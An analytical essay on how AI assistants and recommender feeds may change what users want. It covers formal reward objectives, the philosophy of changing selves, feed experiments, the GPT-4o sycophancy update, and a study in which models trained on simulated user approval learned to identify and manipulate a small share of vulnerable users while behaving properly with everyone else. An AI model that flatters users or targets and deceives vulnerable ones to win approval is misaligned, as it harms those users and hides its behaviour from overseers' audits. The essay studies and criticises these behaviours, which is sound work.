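Serving a person's initial preferences can also mean changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

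In the paper, Derek the poet gives −10 to every step of his new life. Suppose the initial, ambitious Derek gives each of those steps 10 and his present life 0 (both figures are invented). Ten steps as a poet then total 100 by the initial Derek's scores and −100 by the poet's. An AI that maximises initial reward gets Derek to start writing and keeps him at it. It would do the same if the poet gave each step −1,000, because it counts only the initial Derek's scores.

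Derek has stopped wanting to be a poet, so the AI is making him suffer for something he no longer values. One could defend the AI on the grounds that he knew poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. Some people do choose a hard life for their work, and it would be patronising to stop them, but unlike Derek, they still value the work while they suffer for it.

Optimizing for final reward does no better. The best plan under this objective is to keep Derek a poet until the last step and then let him go back to his old life. His ambition returns, and he approves of all the years he hated at the time.

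### Objectives meant to prevent influence

Natural-shift reward is

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | no action by the AI) R_θ(t).

This objective weights each version of a person by the probability that she would have been that version at that step if the AI had done nothing. This allows for her growing up without letting the AI decide who she becomes. But it doesn't reward the AI for helping her become wiser than she would have been anyway. It also fails in Derek's case, because he would have kept his ambition and never acted on it if left alone. The objective therefore serves the ambitious Derek, and the AI pushes him into poetry.

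Constrained real-time reward selects the policy with the highest real-time reward among those under which the person's cognitive state develops with the same probabilities as it would without the AI. This rules out influence by definition. But a cognitive state includes beliefs, so the constraint also rules out teaching Alice anything about nutrition that she wouldn't have learned anyway, and often the only policy left is to do nothing.

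Myopic reward counts only R_{θ_t}(t), the reward at the present step as judged by the person's current preferences. This removes the incentive to work towards later rewards, but it has the usual drawbacks of a short horizon, such as encouraging clickbait.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues describe how YouTube in 2016 picked each video by the watch time it predicted for the whole session. Such a system looks only one choice ahead, but the watch time it predicts depends partly on its later choices. Engineers then retrain it on the sessions it has produced, which improves both its predictions and its choices. If the predictions are accurate enough and users' behaviour stays stable, repeating this leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. Those conditions rarely hold exactly, but a company could reasonably believe its feed was myopic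 and be wrong.

### The right self, or all of them

Privileged reward, Σ R_{θ*}(t), scores everything by one state, θ*, that the designer has chosen as the right one. For example, θ* could be the state Alice would be in if she were calm and well informed. The results are good if the choice is good, but someone has to decide which state is right.

One such proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), would have AI serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Nobody can put Alice in that state and ask her, and even describing the state involves disputed judgments. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. He sticks with £140 because he cares much less about his life after retirement than about his life now. Whether his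 ideal self would pay more depends on whether caring less about one's future is irrational, which philosophers and economists disagree about.

The last objective avoids choosing among the versions by giving each of them a veto. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if nobody involved would rather walk away. It has the advantage of not requiring anyone to compare one version's scores with another's.

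Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which the test works. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both, like the undecided Taylor, would rather have either career than stay stuck. Persuading Taylor to take either career therefore passes the test, so the test doesn't determine which one the AI should choose.

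Usually the only policy that passes is doing nothing. The original Bob gives 100 to being left alone for ten steps. A single exposure to conspiracy content would lower his total to 90 − 100 = −10, so he vetoes it. The tired version of Diana vetoes every nudge to exercise from her AI trainer. In general, if even one version of a person ranks doing nothing above every other policy, no other policy can pass.

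Every version of a person that the AI could produce has a veto, even if producing it would take methods the AI would never use. If the assistant could brainwash Alice into despising vegetables, that hypothetical Alice could block it from helping the real Alice. An AI that is better at changing people may therefore be allowed to do less for them.

### What each objective recommends

The table shows the best policy under each objective in four of the paper's examples, assuming the AI has at least three steps.

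| Objective | Bob and conspiracies | Derek and poetry | Clickbait | Diana and exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show him them | Leave him alone | Only at the last step | Nudge her |
| Final | Show him them | Push him until the last step | Never | Nudge her |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him | Always | Leave her alone |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Push him | Always | Leave her alone |
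| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Never | Leave her alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Push him | Yes, while readers trust the feed | Leave her alone |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| Unambiguously desirable | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Never | Leave her alone |

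Carroll and colleagues think it is right to leave Bob and Derek alone and to show honest articles. They find it hard to say whether the trainer should nudge Diana, and consider leaving her alone more or less acceptable. By these standards, constrained reward and unambiguous desirability do best, but only because doing nothing is a decent answer in all four cases, though it would be a poor one for a tutor.

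Bob's and Diana's columns match in every row because their scores are the same. Any general formula applied to those scores gives the same result for both, so adding a ninth wouldn't provide a reason to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone.

One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Perhaps Diana signed up for the trainer, and Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Adding such facts could distinguish the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on leaving them out, but they doubt that anyone could record every relevant fact in practice. They are probably right, but a designer could record some, such as whether the person asked for the change and whether she could have stopped it.

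### Parfit, Paul and Pettigrew on changing selves

Philosophers have mostly asked how people should choose for themselves when their values will change. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) criticises the theory that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself over one's whole life. This theory lets a person favour herself over other people, but not the present over other times. Parfit finds this combination unstable because a person who asks what she should do is asking what she should do now, and if a reason can hold for her without holding for anyone else, it can also hold for her now without holding later. On the rival view, which he calls the Present-aim Theory, a reason can disappear when the aim behind it does.

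In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper attributes to Parfit the stronger thesis that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Luper doubts Parfit's argument for this thesis, but denies that the thesis commits Parfit to indifference about whether events after our deaths fulfil our desires.

If the thesis is right, nobody should keep Derek at his desk for the sake of an ambition he has lost, but it doesn't follow that Alice should get her fast food. Parfit's more demanding version of the Present-aim Theory is concerned with what would best fulfil the desires a person would have now if she knew the facts and were thinking clearly, excluding any irrational ones. If Alice still wants to be healthy and is just hungry, refusing may serve her present desires better. If she has decided that good food matters more to her than a few extra years, her old instruction is no longer a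 reason to refuse.

The theory is less helpful if the assistant itself removed her concern for her health. She may now have no reason of her own to eat well, but that doesn't excuse the company for taking the reason away.

Cass Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test assesses a nudge by people's own judgment of it afterwards. He and L. A. Paul criticise the test using Paul's work on personally transformative experiences, which change a person's values. In Pettigrew's example, the government nudges a man who prefers to stay childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, although it pushed him towards a life he didn't want and changed his values so that he would approve.

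Expecting to be glad of a choice afterwards can be a poor reason to make it, even when nobody is manipulating anyone. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and be glad she had this one, but she still ought to wait. For the same reason, an assistant can't justify soothing Alice's worries by predicting that she will thank it.

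Paul concludes, more radically, that there is no rational basis for choosing to change oneself in such ways. If she is right, an assistant can't use better predictions to decide whether to encourage a man to have children. It could still help him talk to parents and to happily childless people, and leave the choice to him. That seems a good way to treat him even if Paul is wrong, though the choice of whom he talks to could influence him.

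In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew argues that people can choose rationally even when their values may change. He treats a person as a group of selves with different values who have to reach a decision together. Each self scores the possible outcomes, and its scores count according to the weight given to that self.

Suppose a man's present self gives 8 to staying childless and 5 to adopting. If he adopts, his future self will give that life 9. If he doesn't, his values will stay the same and his future self will give 8. (The numbers are invented.) With weight w on his present self and 1 − w on his future one, staying childless scores 8 and adopting scores

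5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w.

He should adopt if w is less than a quarter. Otherwise his present reluctance prevails or the options tie.

This approach has an advantage over the fixed objectives for an AI because the weights can vary. A designer could give full weight to the parent's later love for his child and none to Bob's enthusiasm for conspiracy theories. But giving Bob's later self no weight assumes that the change was illegitimate, which is the difficult thing to determine. Carroll and colleagues add that a person's plans may contradict each other if he reassesses the weights at every decision. His present scores may also already reflect how much he cares about his future selves, in which case the weights would count that concern twice.

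Pettigrew also considers a simpler fix to the test for nudges, asking for people's approval both before and after the nudge. This would protect the man who doesn't want to adopt, but Pettigrew argues that it still fails. Carroll and colleagues describe his alternative as requiring people to approve both before and after by a "global" standard, which already gives some weight to what they value at other times. Unambiguous desirability extends the before-and-after idea to every version of a person that an AI could produce.

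### Whether doing nothing is neutral

Three of the eight objectives compare an AI with one that does nothing, but it is often unclear what "doing nothing" means. When Alice asks for fast food, her assistant could do nothing by not answering, and she might go to bed hungry. It could also pass on the order without comment. Or "doing nothing" could mean that the company never built the assistant, in which case Alice might have asked her sister to keep an eye on her diet. The assistant's measured influence on her is different under each comparison.

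Carroll and colleagues had to make such a choice in their clickbait example. They treat showing honest articles as doing nothing, because they expect a feed ranked by readers' votes to show those articles by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

A deeper objection is that Alice's life without the assistant isn't free of influence either. Fast-food companies advertise to her, and other companies' feeds show her burgers. If these influences would have made her stop caring about her diet, the constrained objective forbids her assistant from preventing it, even with honest reminders that she asked for, because it treats the advertisers' influence as natural and the reminders as interference. Kanwal and Tran go further, arguing that people form their preferences through interaction instead of just revealing them. On that view, there may be no uninfluenced preference for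 an AI to leave alone.

A baseline can be useful without being neutral. If the assistant caused Alice to give up a diet she would otherwise have kept, the company should answer for its product's effect on her. But a product that leaves people with the preferences advertisers would have given them anyway deserves no special credit.

### Two recent proposals

A designer could also ask why a preference changed before deciding whether to follow it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) recommends this for AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments. If someone's later answers come from better-formed views, the AI should follow them. If she changed her answers because she stopped considering all the information, it could be right to ignore the change. If her views are still forming, the paper suggests showing her more cases and waiting.

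This avoids lock-in, because the AI can follow a real change of mind. It also avoids the worst failure of final reward, because the AI doesn't automatically follow the latest answer. But two people who give the same answers may have changed their minds for different reasons, so the AI would need evidence beyond the answers. Showing someone more cases until her views settle can also influence where they settle, especially if the AI chooses the cases.

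Kanwal and Tran warn that serving a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent her longer-term commitments. The constraints they proposed in 2026 permit some influence, so they avoid both locking in her preferences and the paralysis that comes from requiring unambiguous desirability. But they test whether she approves in hindsight, which has the same weakness as final reward, since the AI could shape the preferences she later uses to judge it.

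Neither proposal fully settles what Alice's assistant should do, but Alice could settle some of it herself. Her original instruction was a preference about how to treat her later preferences, which the model behind the eight objectives can't represent directly. When she gave it, the assistant could have asked what would count as changing her mind, so that she agreed to the terms in advance. She might have said that it should refuse at first but give in if she still wanted the food the next day, or if her doctor said her condition had cleared up. This arrangement would protect her much less if the assistant spent that day telling her not to worry about her health.

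## Whether feeds and assistants change what people want

It matters more which version of Alice an AI serves if the products people already use greatly change what they want. The mathematics shows only that training can reward such changes, and the simulated users changed because researchers had programmed them to. To study real people, researchers change the feed or chatbot of a randomly chosen group and compare that group with the rest.

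A study's findings depend on whether it measures behaviour, opinions or preferences. Suppose researchers gave an app like Ines's to half of a group of novel readers. If this half then watched more clips, their behaviour would have changed, but perhaps only because the app is full of clips, and not because they had come to prefer them. If they also came to believe that long novels make people lonely, an opinion would have changed. An opinion is a view about what is true or right, and it can change without affecting what anyone wants to read. To show that a preference had changed, the researchers would have to offer both halves the same choice between clips and novels, preferably months later and away from the app, and find that the two halves chose differently. The main field experiments on feeds have not done this, though one comes close.

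### More clicks without new tastes

What people click on can change for a long time even if their tastes stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a temporary content-moderation campaign, which a platform ran to promote a social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, even after it ended. The researchers found evidence that this lasting effect came from the recommender system rather than from new interests. The campaign temporarily changed what people clicked, and the system learned from those clicks and kept giving people a different mix of content afterwards. The researchers suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover interests their users already have.

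What people click on can also change without their opinions changing. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants began with one video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The others got two from each side. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the experiment and right after it, and the researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

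The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations did, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But people picking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points because the list had changed, so these shifts are not evidence of a new taste for partisan videos. People did favour their own side by four or five points more than random picking would produce, but they did so with balanced recommendations too, so they probably already had that preference.

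In three experiments with about 2,500 participants each, nearly all the effects on attitudes toward the policies were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right on the scale, and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Liu and colleagues calculated that their experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of between 0.02 and 0.04. In a fourth experiment, they took away the choice of videos and showed some people a sequence that became more and more extreme, and again reported no substantial effect on attitudes.

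The researchers chose the first video at random, and that choice did affect moderates' opinions, so participants could be persuaded. Slanting the recommendations that followed made little further difference.

A partisan feed wasn't always more engaging. In one experiment, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who had started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner when the recommendations were slanted. In the real YouTube recommendations that the researchers collected, extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones rather than to ever more extreme ones.

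Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, far less than many people watch in an evening. Liu and colleagues reply that persuasion experiments are usually much shorter. The median exposure in comparable studies from the same journal over a decade was 101 seconds, and some of those studies changed people's views even on entrenched subjects such as immigration. This is a good reply to the objection that 23 minutes is too short to persuade anyone, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show what happens to somebody who watches every night for a year. They also couldn't rule out effects on a small group of unusually susceptible people.

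### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what people said they wanted with what a feed gave them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each person, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as whether somebody would reply or linger for two minutes. Participants read all the posts in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

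The researchers report differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily vary. A rise of 0.12 standard deviations would typically move someone in the middle of a group of 100 up about five places.

People said they wanted the algorithm's political posts less than those in the chronological feed, rating them 0.18 standard deviations lower, although they rated its posts slightly higher overall (by 0.06). Its political posts also expressed much more anger (by 0.75), and people felt worse about their political opponents after reading the posts it selected (by 0.17). Yet experiments inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with this feed than with the chronological one.

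This result describes a mismatch at one moment and doesn't show that anyone had changed. It is slight evidence against the suspicion that Twitter had led people to want whatever it showed them. The participants used Twitter at least a few times a week, so if the feed had shaped their wants that way, they would probably have welcomed its political posts. But nobody knows what they would have said before they joined Twitter, and some may have enjoyed angry posts without wanting to admit it.

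Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the posts each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better. Still, a feed that shows people what they say they want could leave them hearing less from anyone who disagrees with them.

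### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 1,200 of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as switching it off.

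The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Each column compares people who switched with similar people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
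| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on were clearly different from zero, and they were small but not trivial. For example, 25.2% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shifts seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

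The content of the feeds is a likely explanation. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and a smaller share from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

Most of these outcomes are opinions, but policy priorities are closer to preferences because they concern what people want the government to deal with first. Even priorities might change because of a belief, since someone who reads about crime every day may conclude that there is more of it. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties, which are probably harder to change, stayed the same.

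The best evidence of a changed preference comes from the accounts people chose to follow. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Following an account also affects the chronological feed, so the algorithm's influence on whom people follow continues even when it no longer selects the posts. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could record, people who had switched to the algorithm had chronological feeds with 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who hadn't switched.

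Such a choice is still weaker evidence than it looks. Unfollowing an account takes a little effort, so people may keep following accounts they no longer care about. Others may have found accounts they would have liked earlier if they had known about them. For example, Ines might already like novels and follow a novelist the feed showed her.

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow also explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Someone who has used it for years already follows accounts that it suggested, and keeps seeing them in the chronological feed. This could also explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. These users saw different content and used the platforms less, but the researchers found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

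The explanation is plausible, but the X experiment doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't switch the algorithm on for a random group and then off again for the same people. Users who had already chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated than other users. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they liked to control what they saw.

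The experiment also doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. It may have learned that such posts held people's attention. The researchers mention a platform owner's preferences as an influence on such effects. Either way, the change in users' opinions may have been a side effect that didn't improve the algorithm's score.

### What a seven-week trial can miss

Suppose a feed shifted Ines's tastes by 0.01 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks, they would have shifted by 0.07, which an experiment the size of the one on X could easily miss. At the same pace, the shift would exceed 1.5 after three years, enough for her friends to notice. But nobody can work out the three-year effect by multiplication, because tastes may stop moving once they suit the feed, and because people get bored.

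The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X experiment works, suggests that opinions about current issues may shift quickly, while deeper political identities take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Another difficulty with longer trials is that the algorithm also affects the comparison group. Milli and colleagues point out that people learn to write posts that an algorithm rewards, and those posts also appear in chronological feeds. Users also choose accounts to follow from what the algorithm has shown them. Comparing the two feeds may therefore underestimate how much the algorithm has changed everybody.

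Effects can also fade with time. Milli's participants reported feeling worse about opponents right after reading each post, and those feelings might have faded within hours. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges got people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

A more drastic test is to take people off a platform. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, people who left reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers set in advance. These experiments show that a platform as a whole can influence people, but they can't separate the effect of its ranking from that of users' friends, the news on it, or the time they spend there.

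There is good evidence that feed ranking changes what people see and click, and fairly good evidence that one platform's ranking moved some people's opinions within weeks. The X experiment found no effect on party loyalty, hostility between parties or well-being, and the YouTube-style experiments found almost no effect on attitudes. None of this work shows a feed changing people's tastes because the new tastes raised its score.

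### The update that flattered everyone

With assistants, part of the score can come directly from the user's approval. This caused a problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The release took place over a Thursday and Friday, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

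OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not report testing each change separately for its effect on sycophancy.

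OpenAI had tested the model before release. The results of its standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, were generally good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked the new one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users approved, which it later called the wrong decision.

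The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on user approval, the same kind of evidence that had helped cause it. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they are likely to approve of the flattering model in a test too. The testers' unease was valuable because they were judging the replies by a different standard.

In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of. But rewards over a longer period can also favour influence that takes time to work, as they did with Bob, so the remedy's success depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. OpenAI also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, which doesn't have this weakness.

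If OpenAI is right about the cause, the episode shows that training on users' approval can make a real product more sycophantic. It provides little evidence about the effect on users, because OpenAI reported no measurements of whether anyone's beliefs or wants changed over those few days.

### Two users in a hundred

Five months earlier, Williams and Carroll (2024) had reported a more alarming version of the same problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

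This kind of targeting takes no more planning than the remarks about Marta's choir did. Suppose gullible users tend to mention early on that they always trust their first instinct. If a manipulative reply earns a thumbs-up after such a remark and a thumbs-down otherwise, training will make the reply more likely only after that remark.

This makes the problem hard to detect. If 2% of a company's users are vulnerable and it reads the conversations of 50 users picked at random, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 is vulnerable. Average ratings don't help much either, because 98 satisfied users outweigh two who have been harmed, and those two may be giving the highest ratings of all.

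By contrast, the GPT-4o update flattered people so widely that OpenAI noticed within days, and nothing in the company's account suggests that the model singled anyone out. A model that behaved badly with only two users in a hundred might have stayed in use far longer. OpenAI found that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. Memory would also give a system more information for telling its users apart.

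Williams and Carroll used simulated users, so they decided how many were vulnerable and what would win those users' approval. Their experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify vulnerable users, if they exist and show signs of being vulnerable. It can't show how many real users are vulnerable or how much a chatbot could change them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

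Sycophancy might be harmless if people discounted it, as they discount a waiter's praise for their order. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people discount sycophancy when they ask AI for advice about other people.

The researchers first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked 2,000 cases in which the forum had decided that the person had behaved badly. On average, the models told the user that they had not in 51% of these cases. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the example of someone who left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human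 answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. When the study came out, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work to reduce sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

The published article covers three experiments with 2,405 people. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read an AI's verdict. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified in half the conversations and as unjustified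 in the rest.

Participants then answered questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. The percentages show how much higher or lower the answers were among people who had the sycophantic AI.

| Measure | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
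| Trust in the AI's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Willingness to repair the relationship meant that participants agreed they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, as one would hope, since they knew more about those conflicts than any chatbot did. Whether the chatbot sounded friendlier or more machine-like made no difference to how people judged the quarrel. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as fair and objective about as often as the critical one, so they don't seem to have discounted its praise.

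These effects are hard to interpret because the other chatbot was instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may have come from the critical chatbot talking people into apologising, rather than the sycophantic one talking them out of it. A third group that got balanced advice, or none, would have helped to separate the two.

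It is also unclear whether the people who apologised less were making a mistake. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong. But for the real conflicts, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations and heard only one side. Some of these participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot that told them so would have given good advice, though only because it tends to side with users.

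All the outcomes are self-reports collected right after a single session. Nobody checked whether people later apologised or came back to the chatbot, so the "dependence" in the title is based on people saying they would use it again. Trials that follow people for weeks have mostly studied companionship instead.

Even if the researchers are right about the effect, it may not be the kind of preference shift that worries people about Marta's assistant. Suppose Marta has quarrelled with her sister and a chatbot convinces her that she was right. She may stop wanting to apologise, but only because she now believes she has nothing to apologise for. She may still want to be close to her sister as much as ever. The researchers found some support for an explanation of this kind, since the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. If somebody reminded Marta of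 her sister's side, her wish to apologise might return.

False beliefs can still do lasting damage. If Marta doesn't apologise, her sister may stop calling, and after a year of silence Marta may come to care less about her. No experiment on sycophancy has run long enough to test this.

### What would connect the evidence

Researchers have changed real users' feeds for weeks and measured the results, but they rarely know what an algorithm learned or why. With assistants, they know more about the causes of sycophancy than about its effects. OpenAI has described a reward that probably made its model more sycophantic, and Cheng and colleagues have shown that people like sycophantic advice, which gives companies a reason to keep supplying it. But the evidence about how such advice affects people comes from short sessions with text that researchers had commissioned.

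Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which conversations with AI reliably changed people's beliefs. These experiments measure what a model can do when somebody sets out to persuade, but they don't show that ordinary training leads an assistant to change what its users want.

A company could connect these pieces by running the same kind of trial that would test a feed's incentives, but for a year, and with an assistant trained on users' ratings compared to one trained without them. Before and after, the company would ask people what they want from their evenings and their families, and check some of the answers against what they do. It would also have to look separately at the people whose answers changed most, since an average could hide them. If the two groups still wanted much the same things after a year, that would be the most reassuring evidence yet about assistants. The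 company should publish the result whichever way it comes out.

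## What AI companions do for loneliness and belonging

In 1995 the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that the need to belong is a basic human motive. People need frequent, mostly pleasant contact with a few others, and they need to see this contact as part of a lasting bond in which they care about each other. Contact or concern alone meets the need only partly. For example, couples who live on different continents can be miserable even when they are sure of each other, and a waiter who chats with fifty customers a day can still be lonely.

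A companion chatbot can give users as much contact as they like, but lasting mutual concern is harder to provide. The bond may not last, since the company can change the chatbot or shut it down. Users often feel concern for their chatbot. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, report that people who use Replika, a popular companion app, feel bad about the idea of resetting their chatbot because of what this would do to it. But people disagree about whether a chatbot can feel or show any concern in return.

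Baumeister and Leary wrote that people need to perceive such a bond. Taken literally, this means a chatbot could meet the need just by giving Marta the impression that it cares. But they were writing about human relationships, where people tend to discover that an impression is false. A friend who doesn't care about Marta probably won't visit her in hospital. Nobody expects a chatbot to visit, so her impression of it may never be tested in this way.

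They also expected that one relationship could replace another to some extent, and that people with enough relationships would look for fewer new ones. That would explain how a chatbot could weaken Marta's interest in the choir just by keeping her company.

### What makes people grow attached to a chatbot

People get attached to many things besides other people. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) compares AI companions with other targets of attachment. A teddy bear is always there but never answers. A celebrity has an inner life but doesn't know the fan. A dog responds and doesn't judge, but it can't follow a story about a bad day at work. Friends can, but they are sometimes asleep, busy or critical. A companion chatbot seems to combine the advantages of all of these.

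De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to their close friends, and only family members ranked higher. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. The difference may come from the products' design, but people who choose a companion app may have had fewer close friends to begin with.

Constant availability matters because people often need comfort when nobody is free to give it, such as late at night or right after a quarrel with the person they would normally call. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds that confiding in a friend can be embarrassing or feel like imposing. It argues that many people start getting comfort from AI without looking for it. For example, someone who asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a kind reply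 may start with the complaint next time.

Human friendships usually deepen as both sides reveal more about themselves, and chatbots can imitate this. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score how much people and ChatGPT disclosed to each other. In typed conversations, ChatGPT disclosed about as much as the user did. ChatGPT has no personal life to reveal, so at least some of its disclosure must have been imitation.

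Agreement works partly by making people feel heard. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a bot that could only do basic tasks. Feeling heard explained people's relief from loneliness better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. A chatbot can make people feel heard without flattering them, but training on users' approval may reward both.

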